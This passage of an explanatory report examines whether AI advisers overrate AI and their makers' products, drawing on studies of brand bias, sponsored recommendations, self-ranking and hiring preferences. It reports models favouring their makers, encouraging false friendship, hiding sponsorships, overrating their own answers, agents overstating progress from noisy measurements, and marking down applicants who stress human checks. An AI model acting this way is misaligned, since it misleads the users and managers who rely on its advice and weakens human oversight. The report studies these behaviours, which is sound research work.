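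*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to count chatbot answers that serve the chatbot's maker. It is a benchmark of "dark patterns", design tricks that get people to do things they didn't intend. The researchers put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models judge the 9,240 answers. Among the answers to the prompts on each theme, 29% showed brand bias, which means they made the chatbot's company or products look better, and 77% showed "user retention".

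The second figure is weaker evidence for an engagement reward than it sounds, because it is based on a narrow definition of user retention. An answer counted only if the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. That would include a chatbot telling a lonely person it will always be their friend, but not an adviser asking for approval rights over payments, unless the adviser also tried to befriend the user.

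Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to draw out bad behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter it. Developers have since replaced all 14 models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The models also ran without the hidden instructions that companies give their commercial chatbots, which could reduce or increase the bad behaviour.

Brand bias ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4, and this spread is more informative than the averages. If models simply absorbed a general enthusiasm for AI from their training text, we might expect them to be more alike. Something about particular developers or products probably matters, but it need not be a reward for promoting the brand. Kran and colleagues suggest, for example, that brand bias may be hard to produce in a model that is clearly weaker than its competitors. In their summary, they also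 describe some models as explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but a count of biased answers cannot establish that.

The judging was also somewhat biased. Gemini, one of the three judges, rated brand bias in answers from its own model family as less deceptive than the GPT and Claude judges did.

### Instructions to favour a product

A deployer can skip training and write what it wants into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. For example, an accounting software company could tell its adviser to steer customers towards the premium automation package. Customers would not normally see the instruction.

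Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle such conflicts of interest. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and gave each two flights it could recommend. One was from a sponsoring airline and cost nearly twice as much. On average across different kinds of customer, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

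One version of the system prompt asked the models to prioritise the sponsors' flights, another asked them to guide customers towards buying those flights, and a third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. Wu and colleagues describe these as suggestions, which left the model free to put the customer first. But a model that recommended the more expensive sponsored flight was still doing roughly what its deployer had asked. The experiment measures how far models will go along with a deployer at the user's expense, and is only weak evidence of what they would do without being asked.

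In a follow-up, the researchers told the models that the site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. The models responded fairly consistently to how the more expensive flight would affect the customer's finances, but much less consistently to the size of the commission. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could do little to increase the rate. Still, this looks more like complying with a request than calculating what the company would gain.

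The slant mostly did not involve outright falsehoods. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. When they did, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a manager could not find the problem by checking those facts.

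One experiment comes close to testing how instructions affect a model's advice about using itself. Wu and colleagues gave models maths problems that they could easily solve and instructed them to promote commercial study services such as Chegg when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a sponsored service in 25% of its answers and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did. These services compete with the chatbot for the student's attention, so the models were recommending less use of themselves. A model that follows such instructions would presumably also recommend itself if it were the sponsored product, but none of the sponsors in these experiments was the model's own maker.

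Developers' training can override a deployer's instructions. Wu and colleagues tested models with payday lenders as the sponsors and a user in financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the loans, while every other model did so at least 60% of the time. Instructions to put the customer first also worked on many models, but they backfired on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after being told to consider only the customer's interests. Nobody has a good explanation for this.

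Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The openly available models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments), the rates fell to 1.0% and zero respectively.

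A table of plans for the invoices might not have the same effect. The two flights differed mainly in price, which the model had been given, so a table made the right choice obvious. The plans would differ in estimated savings, and the adviser would make those estimates itself.

Maier and colleagues also show that a scoring fault can distort such percentages. Their first attempt gave a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, which wrongly suggested that models hardly ever favour sponsors. The rate was low because the model that judged the answers used up its word allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict.

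AI companies do face the commercial pressure behind these experiments. Google brought advertisements to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Neither fact shows that a company has told a model to slant its advice, since an advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it.

### What developers say they reward

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its "No other objectives" part commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, in Tom's Guide, quotes the company as wanting people to use ChatGPT when it is helpful "and not use it when it isn't".

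Taken at face value, this commitment rules out the reward in the worked example. OpenAI should not train its models to offer further help if the offer brings more people back without helping them more. But the commitment still allows training for time on the site that benefits users, and somebody has to judge which time that is. A developer that overrates its own product would sincerely count having the AI take over the invoices as a benefit.

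The other gap is user satisfaction. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI now prioritizes user satisfaction, task completion and overall usefulness instead of time spent chatting. That is probably an improvement, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more satisfied with the chatbot that wrongly told them they were in the right. A company that measures satisfaction instead of time spent may therefore replace a bias toward longer chats with a bias toward telling users they are right.

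A promise about OpenAI's own training also gives little information about what deployers ask its models to do. The Model Spec covers deployers' instructions separately, in a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when OpenAI's, the deployer's and the user's conflict. In the flight test, OpenAI's models often put the deployer's instructions first.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training, so a slant in the text could pass into the model's advice. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how the loyalty Anthropic expects of Claude would affect its answers to users who want to compare it with competitors, and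 argues that the constitution avoids the question. His question is fair, given that Betley and colleagues found a slant towards Anthropic in Claude.

Documents like these still make it less likely that a developer deliberately rewards self-promotion, because employees and outside researchers can hold the company to what it published. They are much weaker evidence about whether it does so by accident. In the worked example, nobody intended the adviser to ask for access, and a developer could publish a sincere rule against asking while unknowingly using training data that taught the adviser to ask.

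### Training the same model with and without the reward

The main objection to this explanation is that none of the studies behind it trains a model on engagement and then checks whether it recommends a larger role for AI. Williams and colleagues trained models on approval but did not measure advice to use AI more. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people wanted to return but did not train a model on the answers. Kran and colleagues counted biased answers without knowing what had caused them, and Wu and colleagues studied instructions about airlines, lenders and study aids.

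To test this, an experimenter could make identical copies of one model and split them into three groups for further training. The first group gets a reward for helpfulness alone. The second gets the same training, except that the reward also counts whether the user comes back. The third gets the same return rewards as the second, but shuffled at random between conversations, to show whether noise in the reward is enough to change the advice. The training conversations should cover ordinary tasks and exclude questions about whether to adopt AI, because otherwise the experimenter would only learn that models repeat what they practised.

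All the copies then advise on decisions like the one about the invoices, where the choice is between an AI plan and a non-AI plan known to be equally valuable. If the copies trained on returns recommend the AI plan more often than the others do, the reward caused the difference, because the copies differ in nothing else.

The experimenter would need about 1,560 independent answers from each group to detect a rise from 50% to 55%, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect and 5% chance of a false alarm. Each group would also need several separately trained copies, because two training runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

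A beneficiary swap, in which the same job goes to a rival AI system, would then show whether the reward had created a bonus or had only made the copies too optimistic about AI in general. If the groups did not differ at all, that would be evidence against this explanation, at least for that reward and that kind of model.

Data on who comes back is difficult to get. Simulated users return as often as the experimenter programs them to, so a simulation can show whether rewarding a model for return visits affects its advice about adopting AI, but it can't show whether answers that recommend more AI use bring real people back. Testing that requires giving real users one kind of answer or the other at random and recording who returns. AI companies are well placed to run such a test because they already have users and can see who returns. Outside researchers would have to build an audience first,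 and they would need a good reason for training a model to be harder to stop using.

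## The case that the advice is right, or an honest mistake

In late 2026, an adviser with nothing to gain would still often recommend more AI, because AI systems do a lot of paid work well and cheaply. Its recommendation would depend only on a plan's true value and any honest error in estimating that value.

### Reasons to recommend AI

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling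 time is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

Prices have fallen too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. An analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks at the edge of their time horizon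 for roughly 3% of what a human would charge, although they may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

People who use these systems all day value them highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey of the company's researchers about what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. OpenAI's staff are not neutral about AI, but they know the tools well, and computing power and colleagues are both very valuable to them.

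An honest adviser may also have good reason to recommend itself in particular. The company has already connected it to the accounts, trained staff to use it and checked its security. The company would have to repeat that work for a rival, even one that reads invoices equally well. An investigator who ran a beneficiary swap without allowing for this work could mistake sound advice for a bonus.

However, AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work, against 27 hours on METR's tasks, although the agents and the scoring were different. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice.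 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives reasons to expect a gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times know no more about the background than a new hire would, which makes them much easier to match than somebody who has run a company's accounts for ten years.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a single success rate for AI is weak evidence of how well it would handle invoices.

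Models have particular trouble with judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Reading a company's invoices is mostly a task with checkable answers, but deciding whether to give that work to an AI takes judgement. An AI adviser could therefore be better at reading invoices than at advising a company on whether to use it for that work.

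### Code, releases and profits

Software companies keep detailed records of what their staff produce, so they offer some of the best evidence on what AI adds at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company met the target in ten months, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 to 44.3. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

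Some of this growth might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a 46% gain from AI by the end of the study, but stricter methods gave average gains as low as 14%. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

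The extra code created a bottleneck in review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review covered most of the pull requests that no human reviewed. A manager who counts pull requests would see that they doubled, but one who wants staff to understand the company's code might worry. The steady reversal rate is only partly reassuring, because people reverse a change only if they notice a fault in it.

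Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Coding activity is even less closely tied to profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

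These results can all be true. More code does not produce more releases if testing or approval is the slow step, and more releases do not bring in money if customers already had what they wanted. McKinsey's figure counts the companies that report an effect, so it would stay flat even if AI doubled those companies' profits. An adviser that cited the doubling of pull requests as evidence that a plan would raise profits would be making a serious mistake, but it could make the same mistake about a rival's product as easily as about itself.

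METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives another reason why measures of AI's usefulness diverge. People change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker. Suppose the accounts adviser starts writing 40 supplier reports a month, each of which would take a clerk two hours. The adviser can truthfully claim to do 80 hours of clerical work a month, which would appear to save £1,600 at £20 an hour. But if each report is worth only £5 to the company, which is why nobody asked the clerks to write them, the adviser has added £200 of value.

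### Average and marginal value

AI can save a company money overall and still be the wrong choice for the next job. The manager needs to know the proposal's marginal value, which is what this extension would add to what the company already does.

Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a month. Half are in a standard format, and the other half are handwritten or foreign. Each mistake by the AI system that a clerk would have avoided costs £40.

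| Per invoice | 1,000 standard invoices | 1,000 difficult invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time saved | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| Running the AI system | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| Checking its work | −£0.50 | −£1.50 |
| Extra mistakes (1% and 5%) | −£0.40 | −£2.00 |
| Net value | £2.00 | −£0.60 |

If the AI system takes all 2,000 invoices, the company saves £1,400 a month, or 70p an invoice. The adviser could truthfully cite that saving in support of taking everything. But the company would save £2,000 a month if the clerks kept the difficult invoices.

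Even if the AI system cost nothing to run, the company would still lose 50p on every difficult invoice, because most of the cost lies in checking and mistakes. If the system read difficult invoices more accurately, and the rate of extra mistakes on them fell from 5% to 3%, the company would gain 20p on each one. At the current rate of progress that might take only months, so the manager could sensibly refuse now and ask again next summer.

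Suppose the improvement arrives and the difficult invoices are worth £200 a month, or £2,400 a year. Connecting the foreign suppliers costs £1,000. The company also has a 10% chance of having to undo the change at the end of the year, which would mean spending £20,000 to hire and train new clerks. The expected cost of undoing it is £2,000, so the plan loses £600 on average in its first year. The plan may still pay off over several years, but a pilot that keeps the clerks in place would avoid most of the risk.

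Falling returns appear in real use as well. In METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. Each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Across six runs, it estimated horizons of zero to $3,000. The best agents beat humans on small budgets and then fell behind, perhaps because they could find only certain kinds of improvement and used them up.

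At the expenditure horizon, the agent has achieved as much per dollar as a human on average, but the last dollars spent on it have bought less than they would have from a human. A company should therefore stop paying the agent earlier, when another dollar would buy the same improvement from either. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these figures come from, and METR expects that on some problems agents will eventually stop falling behind humans at all.

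Additional use can still be worth its cost. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. That works out at roughly $45 for each additional pull request, which is more than twice the April average of $19 but much less than a day of an engineer's pay. The calculation leaves out reviewers' time and spending on another tool, and it assumes that the spending caused the whole increase in pull requests.

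In the same study, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in newer code repositories and by 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older ones was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A team that maintains a ten-year-old system would therefore be unwise to expect the company's average gain.

### How an honest adviser could get it wrong

An adviser could overrate AI because its training text overrepresents AI's successes. Suppose 100 companies try an AI system and 30 of them benefit. If 80% of the successful companies write about it and 10% of the others do, the public record will contain 24 successes and 7 failures. A model that learned faithfully from this record would put the success rate at 77% instead of 30%. This sort of error could explain Trabelsi and colleagues' finding that models overestimate AI salaries, but so could other causes.

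Geodesic Research's *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models trained on text about misaligned AI systems became less aligned, and that the effect persisted through later stages of training. The experiments tested good and bad conduct, not enthusiasm for AI, so they show only that models could pick up enthusiasm from training text in the same way.

Training text can also make an adviser underrate AI, since much of it describes older and weaker systems. Time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, are doubling every 3.6 months, so they grow almost sixfold in nine months. An adviser that relied on text from nine months ago would tell some managers to keep work that AI could now do for them. We should not expect honest errors to favour the adviser consistently, as a bonus would.

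General optimism could lead an adviser to recommend AI projects even if it had no specific bias towards AI. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, compared AI-generated and human replies to the same posts on a Reddit investing forum. The AI replies were consistently more bullish, and telling the model to respond as a professional investor reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

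An adviser that added £1,000 to the value of every plan would still rank them correctly, but one that overestimates all benefits by 10% and gets the costs right may not. Suppose redesigning the supplier form brings in £11,000 a month and costs £1,000, while the AI takeover brings in £30,000 and costs £21,000. The form is worth £10,000 a month and the takeover £9,000. The adviser calculates £11,100 for the form and £12,000 for the takeover, so it recommends the takeover. It would make the same mistake about a new warehouse with the same benefits and costs. Optimism of this kind favours large projects over small ones, and plans to hand work over to AI are often large.

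An adviser's advice about its own role also depends on how well it predicts its own performance. In the invoice table, an adviser that expected to make 3% extra mistakes on the difficult invoices, when the true figure was 5%, would sincerely recommend taking them on.

The adviser would need to know more than its average success rate. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An adviser with the same record would need to recognise which tasks it always fails, and a manager would need to know whether the invoices were among them.

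Agents can also misjudge work they have already done. In METR's optimisation experiment, the records of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed progress, but the researchers found no improvement when they retested the final programs, because the agents had been choosing among noisy measurements. If an agent tries 20 useless changes, and the measurement error on each is typically half a percent, the best of them will appear almost 1% faster on average. An accounts adviser that tried 20 ways of reading invoices and reported its best score would overrate itself for the same reason.

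More ordinary failures can also look like finished work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The operator can measure an adviser's overconfidence. If the adviser predicts a 90% chance of reading each of 200 invoices correctly and gets 150 (75%) right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, at least on invoices like those.

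The wording of the question may also matter. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), a paper under review, reportedly finds that superlatives and words such as "now" make models recommend AI more often. Some of that could be reasonable, since someone who asks for the best business to start now may well want to hear about a fast-growing industry. It would be harder to defend if the adviser recommended the new form when the manager asked how to cut invoice errors, but recommended having AI take over when the manager asked for the best way to cut them now, because the invoices are the same in both cases.

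### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to continue an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings and other rewards. An experimenter with both versions could ask each for the same advice and see at which stage a preference for AI appeared.

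If the base model already favoured AI plans as strongly as the finished assistant, the likely cause would be its training text rather than an engagement reward. If the preference appeared only after post-training, something in that stage would be responsible. The second case is plausible, because models seem to acquire much of their bias towards their developers' own countries during post-training.

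But a preference that begins in post-training could be an honest error, learned without any reward for use. An AI company's staff might sincerely overrate AI in the example answers they write, and the model would learn to do the same. A beneficiary swap could distinguish this error from the effect of a bonus.

The comparison is also hard to run, because a base model does not reliably answer questions. Given a request for advice, it might write three more requests. An experimenter can instead write the opening of a reply and compare the probabilities that each version of the model gives to "redesign the form" and "let the AI system handle the invoices". The result will depend on the opening, so the experimenter should try many. For example, a base model will probably favour AI more when continuing a software brochure than when continuing a letter from an accountant. Recent training text also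 includes answers written by older chatbots, so a new base model may have learned a preference that came from another developer's post-training.

If both versions recommended the AI takeover equally often, they might both be right. To find out, the experimenter would need an independent estimate of what the takeover was worth.

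## Does the advice claim more for AI than the evidence supports?

Suppose the company gets that independent estimate by trying each plan in one branch for three months. The new supplier form saves £10,000 a month and the AI takeover saves £9,000. The adviser had predicted £10,200 for the form and £10,800 for the takeover, so it overestimated the savings by 2% for the form and 20% for the takeover.

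These percentages are signed percentage errors:

signed error = 100 × (estimate − actual value) / actual value

Overestimates count as positive errors and underestimates as negative, so an adviser that errs equally in both directions has an average error of about zero. Here the error is 18 percentage points higher for the AI plan than for the form, and that difference is the adviser's excess for AI. The measure uses the difference because an adviser that overestimated every plan by 20% would be too optimistic without favouring AI.

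If the advice is right, the excess should average zero. One trial can't establish this because the branch may have had an unusual three months, so researchers average over hundreds of cases. They also compare AI options with non-AI options that match them in every other recorded respect. These comparisons can still mislead if the records leave something out. Suppose the AI jobs in a set of records are mostly at young firms that pay badly, and the model isn't told which firm is hiring. It will overestimate those salaries because it lacks that information, even if it isn't biased toward AI.

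### How often models recommend AI

Trabelsi and colleagues found that the eleven models they tested put something AI-related on about 75% of their five-item lists, but the share varied by subject. AI appeared on 99% of the lists about start-ups, 99% of those about what to study, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

These rates measure how prominent AI is in the answers, not whether the advice is biased towards it. The questions also invited fashionable answers, because each asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and ten of the 25 start-up questions were about software.

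The lists still matter to anyone who relies on them, because people rarely choose an option that nobody mentions. An adviser could estimate the value of every plan perfectly and still steer the manager towards AI by leaving the supplier form off the list, which tests of its estimates would not catch.

### Salaries and degree counts

To test whether models overestimate salaries for AI jobs, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' estimates with salaries in US government records of employers applying to hire foreign professionals on H-1B visas. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. They gave the models each job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions, and asked for the yearly salary.

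On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the other salaries by 3.5%, an excess of 7.5 points (95% interval 6.2 to 8.8). The excess appeared in all eleven models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before answering might do better.

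They then swapped the titles within 495 pairs of jobs. A model might receive the same position in the same city once under an AI title, such as "machine learning engineer", and once under the title of the matched non-AI job. The AI title raised the wage estimate by 10.2%, but the recorded wages of the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7% higher. Dividing 1.102 by 1.027 gives an excess of about 7.3%, close to the result of the main comparison.

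The swap shows that the title caused the higher estimates. Whether they were too high depends on the 2.7% benchmark, which seems unfair to the models. The recorded figure is the "prevailing wage", a minimum that the US government usually calculates from the occupation, area and skill level. Employers can pay more. Since Trabelsi and colleagues matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level, the prevailing wage could differ little between AI jobs and other jobs, whatever employers actually paid.

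Suppose the prevailing wage for an occupation is $120,000. An employer pays its data analyst $125,000 and its machine learning engineer $140,000, and a model predicts both salaries exactly. The model would still appear to overestimate the analyst's pay by 4.2% and the engineer's by 16.7% when compared with the prevailing wage, a gap of 12.5 percentage points even though both predictions are correct. The same government files contain the wage each employer reported, so someone could repeat the comparison with that better benchmark. Until then, the salary result shows that models predict higher pay for AI jobs than for similar jobs, but it is weak evidence that those predictions are too high.

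The comparison of degree programmes has a fairer benchmark, because the models estimated the same number that the records contain. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 304 annual records of AI programmes at American colleges with 304 records of neighbouring computing programmes, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates each programme awarded in the current year, based on a description of the programme and college and the previous year's number. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than the neighbouring programmes (95% interval 13% to 46%).

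Small misjudgements about tiny programmes can contribute a lot to the 28%, so it doesn't mean that the models predicted 28% too many AI graduates. About a third of the programmes had no graduates, and a percentage error from zero is undefined, so the researchers added one to both the estimate and the true count before comparing them. As a result, guessing one graduate for a programme that had none counts as a 100% overestimate, while guessing 100 for a programme that had 99 counts as a 1% overestimate.

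AI programmes tend to be new, and new programmes have few graduates. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the year before, the excess fell to 15%, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The excess also varied a lot between years. It was 18% in 2022, 54% in 2024, and 8% in 2023, when it could have been due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest excess, at 92%. For five of the eleven models, the excess was too small to distinguish from zero.

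The models probably do overestimate AI in these experiments, but we can't assume the excess is the same size for other questions. A model that overestimates how many people will study AI may still be realistic about what AI can do with invoices. Both experiments also concern AI as a field, which is the broadest meaning of "itself", and a model doesn't benefit when a machine learning engineer's salary is higher.

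### Models that rank their makers' products

A company that has decided to buy an AI system may ask an AI model which one to choose. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank AI companies for work such as coding, maths and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the companies' benchmark results. The models consistently placed their own maker about 0.2 positions higher than its results justified, and OpenAI's models did this most.

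A model would average 0.2 if it moved its maker up one place in one ranking out of five. For a manager who only looks at the top of the list, a move from second place to first matters but a move from fifth to fourth is harmless.

Benchmark scores are a reasonable standard for judging which model is best at maths, but a less complete one for deciding which to use, because price and reliability also count. A model could therefore have good reasons to give an answer that differs from the scores. Its training data may also predate rivals' latest releases, although this would limit its information about its maker's newest products too.

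*Corporate Loyalty*, which tests how models treat news stories about AI companies, checks for this problem by allowing for each model's knowledge cutoff. The adjustment made almost no difference to the results, but they differ from Dubash and Friedler's. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, while there was no evidence that models from Google, Meta or Alibaba did. Betley and colleagues found a third pattern when they asked about the AI bubble, with a slant in Claude but none in GPT. A model may favour its maker on one kind of question and not on another, so a lack of partiality on news stories is weak evidence about product advice.

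A company may also ask an adviser to judge its own work, such as whether its trial on the invoices went well. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality justified. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT models also tended to favour answers from other models in their own family. The bias was small, comparable to a difference of 0.02 between the scores of two leading models, so it would matter mainly when the trial's results were borderline.

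### Choosing between people and algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed the models the evidence, which gives their experiment the clearest benchmark. They first asked eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music. All eight models trusted the experts more, by an average of 5 to 31 points.

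The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The expert was the more accurate one half the time, but in all six tasks tested the models bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert. When the task was to predict how well students would do, they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

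Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their statistical estimates imply the following rates of correct bets on a typical task:

| Models | Correct bets when the expert was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
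| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance when the expert was better than the algorithm. Most of the problem had gone by 2026, and the remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). The newer models seem much better at reading the track record.

Their stated trust, however, moved toward the algorithm. All six newer models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would explain, although the average gap was close to zero, partly because they still preferred experts for subjective tasks. The original finding, that models rate experts as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms, describes models from 2024.

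Some preference for algorithms could be reasonable even after seeing the track record, because ten cases are not many. Suppose a model believed beforehand that such algorithms are right 80% of the time and such experts 65%, and then saw the algorithm get five out of ten right and the expert nine. If it gave its earlier belief as much weight as the ten cases, it should now expect the algorithm to be right 65% of the time and the expert 77.5%, and bet on the expert. Betting on the algorithm would be justified only if the earlier belief deserved as much weight as more than about 27 cases. A belief that strong is possible, but it doesn't fit models that had just said they trusted the experts more.

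The "algorithm" in these bets was an unspecified prediction program, not a chatbot. When Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent" in the trust questions, the 2024 models trusted it even less. So, at least when asked directly, those models did not treat systems like themselves as especially trustworthy.

### Attitudes to AI in hiring

The invoice case is partly about staff, and models' answers show preferences about AI in that area too. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at finding top candidates. They also asked about the reverse claim, so that a model that agrees with everything would score as neutral. They put both claims in twelve languages, thirty times each, and scored the answers from −2 (strongly favours human-only hiring) to 2 (strongly favours AI-assisted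 hiring).

All ten models leaned towards AI, with scores from 0.29 to 1.04. For several of them, the lean came mostly from rejecting the claim that human-only hiring is better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.07, close to neutral, on the claim in favour of AI, but 1.00 for rejecting the opposite claim. It might give a balanced answer to a manager who asked whether AI improves hiring, but would argue against a proposal to keep AI out of hiring.

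Guey and colleagues call this a preference rather than a bias because they have no independent standard for the right answer. AI-assisted hiring still involves people, so the models were comparing people with an extra tool to people without it. A good tool would probably improve hiring, though a bad one could make it worse.

The researchers also point out that the models are judging a technology they belong to, and describe the result as the strongest and most uniform of the six topics they tested. But the models leaned further towards the view that candidates with an employment gap do the job as well as others (0.84 on average, against 0.73 for AI in hiring). All ten models also preferred remote work and a four-day week. Models evidently share many opinions about the workplace, so self-interest isn't needed to explain their agreement about AI in hiring.

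In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), Mao, Guo and colleagues tested how models treat job applicants with different attitudes to AI. They took 566 real résumés that didn't mention AI and had GPT-4o make small changes to each applicant's introduction. One version expressed trust in AI, another stressed human checks and judgement, a third mentioned using AI without taking sides, and a fourth said nothing about AI. The qualifications stayed the same. Seven models then chose the stronger of two versions of the same résumé.

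The score is the percentage of contests that the first version won minus the percentage it lost. A score of 80 with no ties means it won 90% of the contests.

| Contest | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI against uses AI without taking sides | 37 | −34 | −2 |
| Uses AI without taking sides against stresses human checks | 79 | 81 | 72 |
| Doesn't mention AI against stresses human checks | 13 | 58 | 62 |

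Models disagreed about whether trust in AI was an advantage, but all seven marked applicants down for stressing human checks, even though the researchers had kept the wording professional. GPT-4o also did so for jobs such as chef, where an applicant's views on AI should hardly matter.

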